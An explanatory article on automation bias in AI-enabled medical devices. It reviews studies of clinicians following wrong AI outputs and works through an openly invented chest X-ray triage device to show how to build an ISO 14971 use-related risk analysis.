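# Cognitive risk in AI-enabled medical devices: confidence displays, workflow design and uncritical acceptance

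## How a device's output can mislead the clinician who checks it

An AI-enabled medical device uses artificial intelligence for at least one of its software functions. The software can be the whole product, such as a program that analyses X-rays from a hospital network, or part of a machine such as a scanner or a bedside monitor. The output is usually short: a flag, a category, a percentage or a box around a suspicious spot. With most of these products, a clinician then looks at the same image or patient and makes the decision. Hospitals rely on this check to catch the device's mistakes, but the clinician has often already seen the output, which affects how she examines the image or patient.

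The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices since 1995, most of them in its moderate-risk class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The figure comes from a public list that the agency describes as not comprehensive on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, because it finds entries mainly by searching published summaries for AI-related terms. Pouyan Golshani and Mary Joseph examined 1,430 records up to December 2025 and found that the FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 76.5% of them, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). Golshani, a radiologist who founded GigHz, attributes this partly to radiology already having digital images, common file standards and systems that carry a scan to the person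 who reads it.

### Tools that advise, reorder or act alone

The importance of the clinician's check depends on what the device does. Some tools advise by marking images. qXR-Detect, for example, draws boxes around suspicious regions on chest X-rays to support emergency doctors, family doctors and radiologists (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Others advise in prose, such as Aidoc's First Read, which generates preliminary report text from a chest X-ray (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). First Read's breakthrough designation speeds up development and review but does not permit its sale. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the underlying output deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly.

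Other tools change the order in which clinicians read images. FDA's *Product Classification* has an entry for software that identifies or prioritizes urgent images and gives no other information from its analysis. The US regulation, which FindLaw reprints, adds that such a device does not point to a location in the image or remove cases from the queue, and that ordinary care remains the default for every patient. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, for example, flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung so that a specialist can read them sooner. Its clearance summary, which Innolitics reproduces, rules out basing clinical decisions on the tool's results alone.

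A few tools work without a clinician checking their output. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for damage from diabetes. It was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. In Europe, Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* uses the term for software that produces the final report with no doctor involved, and gives the company's chest X-ray product ChestLink as an example. Most recently, the Berlin company Vara announced in September 2026 that it had European certification for a system that can report clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads all the remaining examinations.

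No clinician checks a mammogram that Vara's system has cleared, so safety depends on the model and the monitoring around it. Vara says this monitoring returns a site to full human reading when performance signals leave set limits. When a clinician does check, the device's official category is a poor guide to how much the output influences her. Some products also span several categories. The CT software a2z-Drafter, for example, supports triage, detection and report drafting. Its maker, a2z Radiology AI, says that the physician independently reviews the whole study and remains responsible. That statement describes the intended use, and only observing physicians can show whether their review is independent in practice.

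### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to an automated output and too little to contrary evidence. The research began in aviation, where automated systems had taken over tasks such as navigation and fault detection. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights for *Automation Bias*, which described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilant searching and thinking, meaning that pilots use the cue as a shortcut instead of searching for themselves.

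A laboratory experiment by Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, shows how an automated aid can mislead people even when they have reliable instruments to check it against. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. On six events the aid stayed silent. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

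The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. But the aid itself was right on 88, so students who could check it against perfect instruments were almost exactly as reliable as the aid alone. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit on a simple task, so the numbers should not be applied to hospitals. The more useful finding is that the aid improved average performance but introduced new errors, concentrated where it failed.

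In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors. Adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" beside each recommendation did not reduce them, and telling students that they must verify made no reliable difference. Explaining automation bias to students reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many events that the system did not announce.

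Researchers later documented automation bias in clinical decision support. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when a suggestion presented as AI-generated was wrong. The vocabulary carried over too, and each term below has an example to distinguish it from the others.

| Term | Meaning | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
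| Automation bias | Giving an automated output too much weight and contrary evidence too little | A doctor sees a normal lung on the X-ray, reads "collapsed lung" on the screen and doubts her own eyes |
| Commission error | Acting on a wrong output | A doctor puts a drain into the chest of a patient whose lung is intact, because the device flagged it |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the device raised no flag | A doctor sends home a patient with a collapsed lung because the X-ray carried no flag |
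| Over-reliance | Accepting outputs that the user should reject | A radiologist signs a drafted report that puts a fracture on the wrong side |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting outputs that the user should accept | A nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert after several that made no sense to her |

A clinician can make a commission error either by never looking at the contrary evidence or by looking at it and discounting it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reserves the term for the second case, where clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it; Skitka's definition covers both cases. The difference matters for design because displaying the contrary evidence prominently helps a clinician who had not looked at it, but may not help one who saw it and still believed the device.

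Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no output to check. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 paper proposing a framework for evaluating clinical AI, coins the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert as evidence that the patient is safe. Clinicians who trust the system more are more reassured when it raises no alert. The construct is grounded in theory, so it is more a hypothesis about clinicians than a measurement of them. But people working with these tools raised the same concern in interviews for Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*. They warned that staff under pressure may come to read the lack of a flag as low risk, even with triage tools where a human still reads every image.

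Health Education England lists aversion to AI in general, rejection of outputs that contradict intuition, and alert fatigue, in which staff ignore alerts after too many false ones, as causes of under-reliance. In *The Human Side of AI Medical Devices*, Sridhar gives the example of sepsis software that raises alerts without showing which measurements prompted them. Clinicians learn to dismiss the alerts and eventually dismiss a correct one, though the algorithm may have worked as designed throughout.

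The main device standards do not define "cognitive risk". Here it means the chance of patient harm arising from how a device's output shapes the user's attention, judgement or checking. DI Europe's *Why clinical AI must be designed for humans* applies the term to automation bias and complacency, while Henry's *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-Enabled Software Functions* refers to "cognitive and perceptual risks" and includes misinterpretation and under-reliance. A guide by Rebecca Mathias and colleagues, summarized in TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), lists seven broader "human factors-related risks", including loss of skill, stress from technology and the spread of a device to uses its maker never intended. These three count as cognitive risk here only where they weaken someone's checking and could harm a patient as a result.

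### An invented device

This worked example uses an invented device with fixed, invented figures. The device analyses chest X-rays from an emergency department, flags those that may show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall) and shows a percentage beside the flag. It is an advising tool. Under the FDA's wording, the percentage alone would seem to take it out of the triage category, because it adds information beyond the notification.

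Out of every 10,000 X-rays, 100 come from patients who have a collapsed lung.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device flags the image | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Device does not flag it | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients in a given setting who have the condition, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the device flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the device leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%.

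Both rates look respectable, but neither is the chance that a flag is right, which is what the doctor needs when she sees one. The top row shows that 90 of the 585 flagged patients have a collapsed lung, about 15%. False flags outnumber true ones because healthy patients are so much more common, so a 5% error rate among them produces 495 false flags. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The device is right on 9,495 images, or 95%, while a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99% and would miss every collapsed lung.

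Suppose most of the flags carry confidence figures such as 85% or 90%. A doctor will naturally take "90%" to mean that nine in ten such patients have a collapsed lung. But only 15% of the flagged patients do, so the figures must be too high on average. Confidence figures are well calibrated when they match observed frequencies.

### From a wrong output to a harmed patient

Harm happens in several steps. First the model errs, as it does on 505 of the 10,000 images. Then the screen hides or misstates how uncertain the result is, for example by showing "90%" beside a false flag or nothing beside a missed collapse. Sridhar points out that clean graphics and single values can create a sense of certainty that clinicians then take for authority.

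The workflow can also make accepting the output easier than checking it. Accepting a flag may take one click, while rejecting it means opening an older X-ray and typing a reason as patients wait. Health Education England notes that automation bias is more likely when the output arrives early, because users may stop looking for contrary evidence once a prediction seems reasonable. A clinician who accepts a false flag may insert a needless chest drain, and one who accepts a miss may send a patient home with an untreated collapsed lung.

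A break at any step prevents that harm. A false flag that the doctor overrules costs a minute of her time.

Experience with the device can also weaken a doctor's checking, by leading her to rely too much on unflagged results and too little on flags. With the invented device, 9,405 of every 9,415 unflagged X-rays are truly clear. A doctor who reads 20 unflagged X-rays a shift would meet a missed collapse about once in 47 shifts, and she might never learn of it unless someone told her afterwards. Her experience therefore teaches her to trust the device when it flags nothing. About 85% of flags are wrong, so the same doctor may also be learning to dismiss them.

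Sensitivity and specificity describe only the first step, the model's own errors. Two hospitals might each use the invented device on 10,000 X-rays, with the counts above. Doctors at the first find 8 of the 10 unflagged collapses themselves and overrule 480 of the 495 false flags. Doctors at the second, which is busier and has a clumsier screen, find 3 and overrule 400. If both accept every true flag, the first hospital misses 2 patients and wrongly acts on 15, while the second misses 7 and wrongly acts on 95, even though the device's specification sheet is the same at both. If doctors at the first hospital grew tired of false flags and dismissed 9 of the 90 true ones, they would miss 11 patients, more than the second.

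These totals do not show how the device affected the doctors' judgement, because the second hospital's doctors might have missed the same 7 patients without it. Finding out would require comparable doctors to read the same images without the device's output, just as Skitka had some students fly without the aid.

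## How often clinicians follow a wrong output

The follow rate is the share of wrong outputs that users adopt. Comparing it with how often users make the same error without the device shows how many of the errors the device caused. Suppose 100 clinicians each see a wrong output and 56 of them give the same wrong answer. If 39 would have given that answer anyway, the device caused 17 of the 56 errors, although all 56 patients are at risk. A team needs both the follow rate and the error rate without the device, but most published experiments provide only one of them.

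### Radiologists and planted errors

Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product, though the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

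| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in 19.8% of cases when the suggestion was wrong, so they followed at most about 80% of wrong suggestions. The share could be lower, because a radiologist can also pick a wrong category that the system didn't suggest. Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, who would probably have scored below 80% alone, so the true effect of a wrong suggestion is smaller than the gap between their scores with correct and wrong suggestions. The review adds that a system in clinical use would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the readings. It takes the experiment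 as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how often this happens in routine screening.

A smaller eye-tracking experiment in the same review does include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Such misses are omission errors, and they suggest that a missing prompt can mislead a reader as badly as a wrong one. However, the sample was very small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

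### Chatbots with inserted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output. According to the preprint of their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore diagnostic advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

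Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

Both results are average scores, so they don't show how often physicians followed a wrong output. MedPath's copy of the trial registration shows that even the leading diagnosis could earn partial credit: 18 points for the most accurate answer, 9 for a reasonable alternative and 0 for an incorrect one. The averages also dilute the effect, because half the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, physicians lost about 28 points on the altered ones. Everyone had taken the course, so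 the trial cannot show whether training helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of a warning nudge, also enrolled only AI-trained physicians.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses, to accept or reject an AI recommendation on each of 21 short cases. The recommendation was deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. But nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so there is no baseline. The researchers also recruited through an online panel without verifying credentials, and many of the nurses may not normally make such diagnoses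 alone.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both parts of the follow rate: how often doctors made an AI assistant's mistakes after seeing its output, and how often they made the same mistakes without seeing it. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 consultations, the assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the other 120, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctors.

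When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 aided consultations and 19 of 47 unaided ones. Adjusted for doctor and case, the rates were 55.8% and 38.8%. The difference of 17.0 percentage points has a 95% interval from −2.7 to +36.8, so the experiment does not establish that displaying wrong suggestions caused extra errors. The 55.8% would be misleading on its own, because unaided doctors made the same errors more than two thirds as often. The paper's affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

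All three experiments used general language models. The Medsys product uses GPT-4o without further training, and Choudhury and colleagues drafted their cases and recommendations with ChatGPT. Most authorized devices instead mark or classify an image, which the clinician can also inspect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* hypothesizes that a chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. That possibility is a good reason not to assume that clinicians follow wrong outputs from an X-ray tool as often as those from a chatbot.

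### Working models with their own errors

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested a working image model with its actual errors. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the model's estimate on screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 aided readings (7%), the model was wrong and a participant who had been right without it also gave a wrong answer.

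The 7% is a share of all 560 readings, not a follow rate. Those readings include ones where the model was right and ones where the expert had been wrong the first time, so the share among wrong outputs must be higher. But some of the 38 may have nothing to do with the model. A pathologist might estimate 27% in one session and 23% in the next through ordinary inconsistency, and so cross the threshold. The experts never did a second round without the model, so the researchers could not subtract such cases.

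In another 29 readings, experts who had been wrong on their own switched to the model's correct side. Harmful switches therefore outnumbered helpful ones. A team that measured only average error would have missed this, because the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the model's help.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a figure one has been shown. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

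weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the model's estimate a weight of 0.5. In a related regression, the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the model's had a weight of 0.44. Moving halfway towards independent advice can be sensible, but the experts still moved towards the model's estimate, though less far, when it was worse than their own.

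Half the readings had a 10-second countdown. There were 19 harmful switches out of 280 both with and without it. But with the countdown, the wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, and the weight on the model's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

An autism experiment supports the same conclusion, but with much weaker evidence. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees to decide, using real records, whether to refer each of four children for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, research software called ADIS underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. Participants were right in 62.5% of decisions when the suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was wrong.

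The 40.0% comes from ten decisions, four of them right, so its exact 95% confidence interval is 12% to 74%. The ten decisions covered two children. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's record stating that the child had autism, while ADIS suggested otherwise. Four of the six participants who saw that suggestion got the case wrong, compared with three of the six who read the record without ADIS. The apparent effect of the wrong suggestion on this case is therefore a difference of one participant.

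Participants' confidence was not lower when the system was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.40 after a wrong suggestion and 1.31 after a correct one. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who felt more confident in the aided round had also relied more on the model. A clinician's confidence is therefore a poor sign that she has caught an error.

### Abandoning an answer, or never forming one

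A clinician can follow a wrong output in two ways. She may reach the right answer and then change it after seeing the output, or she may accept the output without working out her own answer. A study's design determines which of these it can detect.

The 2025 radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* recorded participants' answers before and after they saw AI feedback. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. These figures reflect only changes of mind, because everyone had already committed to an answer. Dratsch's radiologists had not recorded a first answer, and their accuracy fell much further. That would fit the idea that committing to an answer protects people from wrong AI feedback, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Rosbach and colleagues' experts are between these two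 groups. They had answered alone in an earlier session, but may not have remembered their answers or formed a fresh view before looking at the model's estimate.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then examining cases where a correct initial decision became incorrect. This works well for a device that clinicians will consult after reading the image. If the product shows its output at once, asking for an initial decision changes the behaviour being studied and will probably make clinicians seem to follow wrong outputs less often than they would in normal use. The team then needs a comparison group that works without the device.

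### How far expertise protects

Most of the experiments that compared levels of experience found that wrong advice had less effect on more experienced clinicians. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a 2025 study of middle-ear infection, reports an index that exceeds 1 when the AI misleads clinicians towards a wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 for medical students, 1.2 for doctors with up to five years' experience and 0.9 for those with at least eleven. In the autism experiment, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, trainees got none of four decisions right, while clinicians who had completed their training got four of six right.

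Researchers disagree about how much automation bias remains among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies of people using AI systems, many of which explained their recommendations. Some studies found that users trusted the AI over their own judgement, while others found little or no sign of this. Findings also conflicted for domain experts, even when the systems offered the same level of automation. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute such contradictions to poorly described tasks, experiments without a realistic context and too little testing with the intended users.

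The pathology experiment gives the sceptics some support. Its participants did a routine task from their own field and switched to the model's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 readings. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that automation bias was not the dominant bias in their study. However, Dratsch's very experienced radiologists were also working in their own field, and they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

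*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) reports a gain of 42.6 points among emergency medicine specialists on subtle cases of collapsed lung and concludes that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard". The figure measures the benefit of AI assistance, not the effect of wrong advice. But a specialist who needs help to see a subtle collapse is also poorly placed to overrule the device when it misses one. It is reasonable to expect experts to follow fewer wrong outputs than trainees, but not to assume they follow almost none.

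Besides expertise, these experiments differed in the share of outputs that were wrong, from about a quarter in the autism study to just over half in Choudhury and colleagues' study. Frequent errors may put participants on guard, so clinicians might more readily follow a device that is rarely wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's experiment may instead have built trust. None of these experiments varied the error rate or the opening run of correct outputs, so both explanations are plausible but untested.

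Incentives differed too. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after each case whether the recommendation had been correct, and added or deducted 10 points. Clinicians at work rarely find out so quickly whether a recommendation was correct, and their mistakes have far more serious consequences.

Case difficulty also seems to matter. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, doctors listed up to three diagnoses for each case. The assistant raised the chance that the list included the right one by 43.9 percentage points on the hardest quarter of cases, and lowered it by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues ranked difficulty by how badly unaided doctors had done, so chance alone would produce some of this pattern. Still, if wrong suggestions distracted doctors who didn't need help, we would expect a loss on easy cases.

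The "AI" label may matter less than it seems. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice was attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Correct advice that clinicians ignore

Making clinicians suspicious of everything the device shows could lower the follow rate, but patients would lose the benefit of its correct outputs. Choudhury and colleagues' participants rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations, or 16.5%. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult written cases. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted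 their first impression, or they may have written poor prompts, but the trial did not test either explanation.

It is unclear whether experts are the most likely to reject correct advice. Leroy and colleagues suspect that experts can be too sceptical, because clinicians who had completed their training were right in only 56% of decisions when ADIS was correct. In the ear-infection study, however, the index of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice fell from 1.1 among students to 0.68 among the most experienced doctors.

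In the radiography study, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. By a rough calculation, an AI that was wrong on one image in ten would raise average accuracy by about 11.6 points (0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8). It would have to be wrong almost three times in four before it lowered average accuracy. However, this average counts all errors equally, and a missed collapsed lung can be far more dangerous than an unnecessary second look.

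### Choosing a figure

The results are easier to compare as extra wrong decisions for every 100 wrong outputs.

| Experiment | Extra wrong decisions per 100 wrong outputs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | 5 overall, 10 among students | The same people before they saw the AI's feedback |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 17 (95% interval −3 to 37) | Doctors who did not see the suggestion |
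| Eye-tracking study of missed cancers | 32 | The same readers without AI |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 37 to 60, depending on experience | The same readers with correct suggestions |

Only Dratsch's figures lack a comparison with unaided decisions, and they probably overstate the effect. A team with no data of its own could reasonably plan for 5 to 35 extra wrong decisions per 100 wrong outputs, and use 60 as a stress test. This range is a judgement based on a few small experiments, not a pooled estimate.

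A team should start near 35 and move down only for a stated reason. The high end suits trainees, hurried work, findings that the device fails to flag, and screens that show the output before the clinician has looked for herself. The low end suits experienced users who record their own reading first and can check the output against the image in seconds. To count all the patients at risk, not just the errors that the device adds, the team also needs the unadjusted share of wrong outputs that users adopt, which was 50% in Choudhury and colleagues' study and 57% in Cusacovich and colleagues'.

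In the example of the invented X-ray tool, doctors at the busier hospital missed 7 of the 10 collapsed lungs that the device had not flagged. The planning range can be used to estimate how many of those 7 misses were due to the device. The estimate is between 0.5 and 3.5, compared with 6 under the stress test.

The same range does not fit false flags. At the top of the range, doctors would take about 173 extra wrong actions on the 495 false flags, but doctors at that hospital acted on only 95 in total. This device's flags are wrong far more often than the outputs in the experiments were, so doctors may have learned to discount them while still trusting unflagged images. The team should therefore estimate missed findings and false flags separately, keep the figure for missed findings near the top of the range, and measure how its own users respond to false flags.

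## Writing the risk analysis

A use-related risk analysis lists each task a user performs with a device, how the task can go wrong, the harm that could follow and the control against it. A development team can use the analysis to base a design decision on an estimate, such as how often doctors miss a collapsed lung that the device did not flag, and a reviewer can then check that decision.

### From task to entry

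The team starts by listing the user's steps in order. With the invented X-ray tool, an emergency doctor opens the image, notices whether it is flagged, reads the percentage, examines the lungs, decides whether one has collapsed, and then treats the patient or sends her home.

The team then splits each task into perceiving, interpreting and acting. A doctor might miss a message that the device could not analyse the image. She might take a missing flag to mean that the lung is intact. Or she might read the image correctly but click on the wrong patient's record. A larger message could fix the first problem and a patient's name beside the button could fix the last, but neither would stop her from misinterpreting a missing flag.

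Each entry in the risk analysis should name an error that an observer could count, such as "The doctor discharges a patient with a collapsed lung after a glance at the image." A team can then test whether a new screen makes that error rarer. "Automation bias" is a possible cause of such an error, so it should not be the entry itself.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability of harm from an accepted wrong output depends on how often the device is wrong, how often the user accepts the error, and how often harm follows. If a device fails to flag 10 collapsed lungs in 10,000 X-rays and doctors accept 40% of those misses, four patients go untreated. If one in four of them deteriorates before anyone notices, one patient per 10,000 X-rays is seriously harmed.

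Teams rarely know all these rates at the start. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, recommends estimating a risk from severity alone when nobody can estimate its probability. This stops a team from writing "unlikely" without evidence. But a team cannot tell from severity alone whether a control works, because most controls reduce the probability of harm rather than its severity. ISO also says that usability evaluations can improve the estimate, and recommends that the risk team include people who know usability engineering and the clinical workflow.

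### The order of controls

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider controls in a fixed order of priority.

1. **Safer design** removes the danger or makes it rarer at its source. ISO's examples for machine learning include the choice of model, checks on training data and entry fields that accept only realistic values.
2. **Protective measures** leave the danger in place but interrupt its path to the patient. ISO's examples include alarms and human oversight with a means of intervening.
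3. **Information for safety** covers warnings, on-screen guidance and, where appropriate, training.

Information is the last choice of risk control because it works only if the user notices, remembers and acts on it. In Skitka's flight experiments, telling students that they must verify the aid's recommendations made no reliable difference.

A confidence percentage belongs in the lowest category of risk control, where ISO lists on-screen information, because it protects a patient only if the doctor reads it and responds correctly. A team may mistakenly list it as safer design because it is part of the screen design.

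In an article for the consultancy Emergo by UL, Henry suggests showing confidence levels and requiring users to check the AI's work when confidence falls below a threshold. The required check is a protective measure, but it would not apply to a false flag marked "90%".

### Two entries for the collapsed-lung tool

The table gives a full entry for a false clearance, where the device fails to flag a collapsed lung, and another for a false flag. The device's error counts are the same as before. All the other rates are invented, and the patient numbers are per 10,000 X-rays.

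| | False clearance accepted | False flag accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether an unflagged X-ray is clear | Decide whether a flagged X-ray shows a collapsed lung |
| Device error | No flag on 10 collapsed lungs | Flags on 495 intact lungs, many with a high percentage |
| Perceiving | The doctor glances at the lung edges and misses a thin line | The doctor sees "90%" before she has studied the image |
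| Interpreting | She takes the missing flag as evidence that the lung is intact | She takes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung |
| Acting | She sends the patient home | She orders more tests or inserts a chest drain |
| Possible harm | The collapse worsens and may become fatal | Delay and radiation from tests; bleeding, infection or lung injury from a drain |
| Before controls | Doctors accept 40%: 4 patients, 1 seriously harmed | Doctors accept 10%: about 50 patients, 2 or 3 of whom get a needless drain |
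| Safer design | The screen never shows "normal" or a green tick | The percentage matches how often such flags are right |
| Protective measure | The doctor records her own reading before the result appears | The doctor marks the lung edge on the image before she can accept the flag |
| Information for safety | A notice that the tool misses about 1 collapse in 10 | A notice that about 15 in 100 flags are right |
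| After controls | Doctors accept 20%: 2 patients, with one serious harm per 20,000 X-rays | Doctors accept 5%: about 25 patients, 1 of whom gets a needless drain |

The rates after controls are only targets until the team has tested the finished design with clinicians. If doctors still accept 35% of false clearances in those tests, the team must change the controls or justify the remaining risk.

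ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to consider risks that the controls themselves create. Suppose the team lowers the threshold for a flag, so the device catches 95 of 100 collapses instead of 90 but also flags 990 intact lungs instead of 495. If doctors still dismissed 2% of correct flags and accepted 40% of false clearances, they would miss 3.9 collapses instead of 5.8. But if the extra false flags led them to dismiss 5% of correct ones, they would miss 6.75, more than before the change.

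The table also leaves out a lost network connection to the device, which would look the same to the doctor as a false clearance. Every X-ray would arrive without a flag, including those of all 100 patients with a collapsed lung. ISO recommends including such "silent" failures when assessing overall remaining risk. A visible "not analysed" status would let the doctor tell the difference, so a lost connection should have its own entry.

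### Whether the device helps overall

The device could cause some misses and still reduce the total number of misses. Suppose that doctors working without it miss 10 of every 100 collapsed lungs. With the device, they dismiss 2% of the 90 correct flags (1.8 patients) and accept 40% of the 10 false clearances (4 patients). They miss 5.8 in all, 4.2 fewer than without it.

misses with the device = (flagged collapses × share dismissed) + (unflagged collapses × share accepted)

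The 40% is the least certain of these figures, so the team should vary it.

| Share of false clearances that doctors accept | Missed collapses per 100 | Compared with 10 unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 7.2 fewer |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 fewer |
| 40% | 5.8 | 4.2 fewer |
| 60% | 7.8 | 2.2 fewer |
| 82% | 10.0 | No difference |
| 100% | 11.8 | 1.8 more |

The benefit disappears if doctors accept 82% of false clearances instead of 40%. It is far more sensitive to how they treat correct flags, because there are nine times as many correct flags as false clearances. If doctors still accept 40% of false clearances, the benefit disappears once they dismiss 6.7% of correct flags instead of 2%. About 85% of this device's flags are false, so alert fatigue could plausibly cause a rise of that size. The benefit also disappears if the device flags only 79 of 100 collapses, which could happen at a hospital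 whose patients or X-ray machines differ from those in the training data.

The net figure does not show how many of the four accepted false clearances are new misses. If unaided doctors would have missed only one of those ten collapses, the device caused three misses and prevented 7.2 others. But the device may fail on images that are difficult for doctors too. If unaided doctors would have missed three of the ten, the device caused one miss and prevented 5.2. The net benefit is 4.2 either way, but relying on the device harms three times as many patients in the first case. A reviewer could reasonably accept that the device helps overall and still require better controls against new misses.

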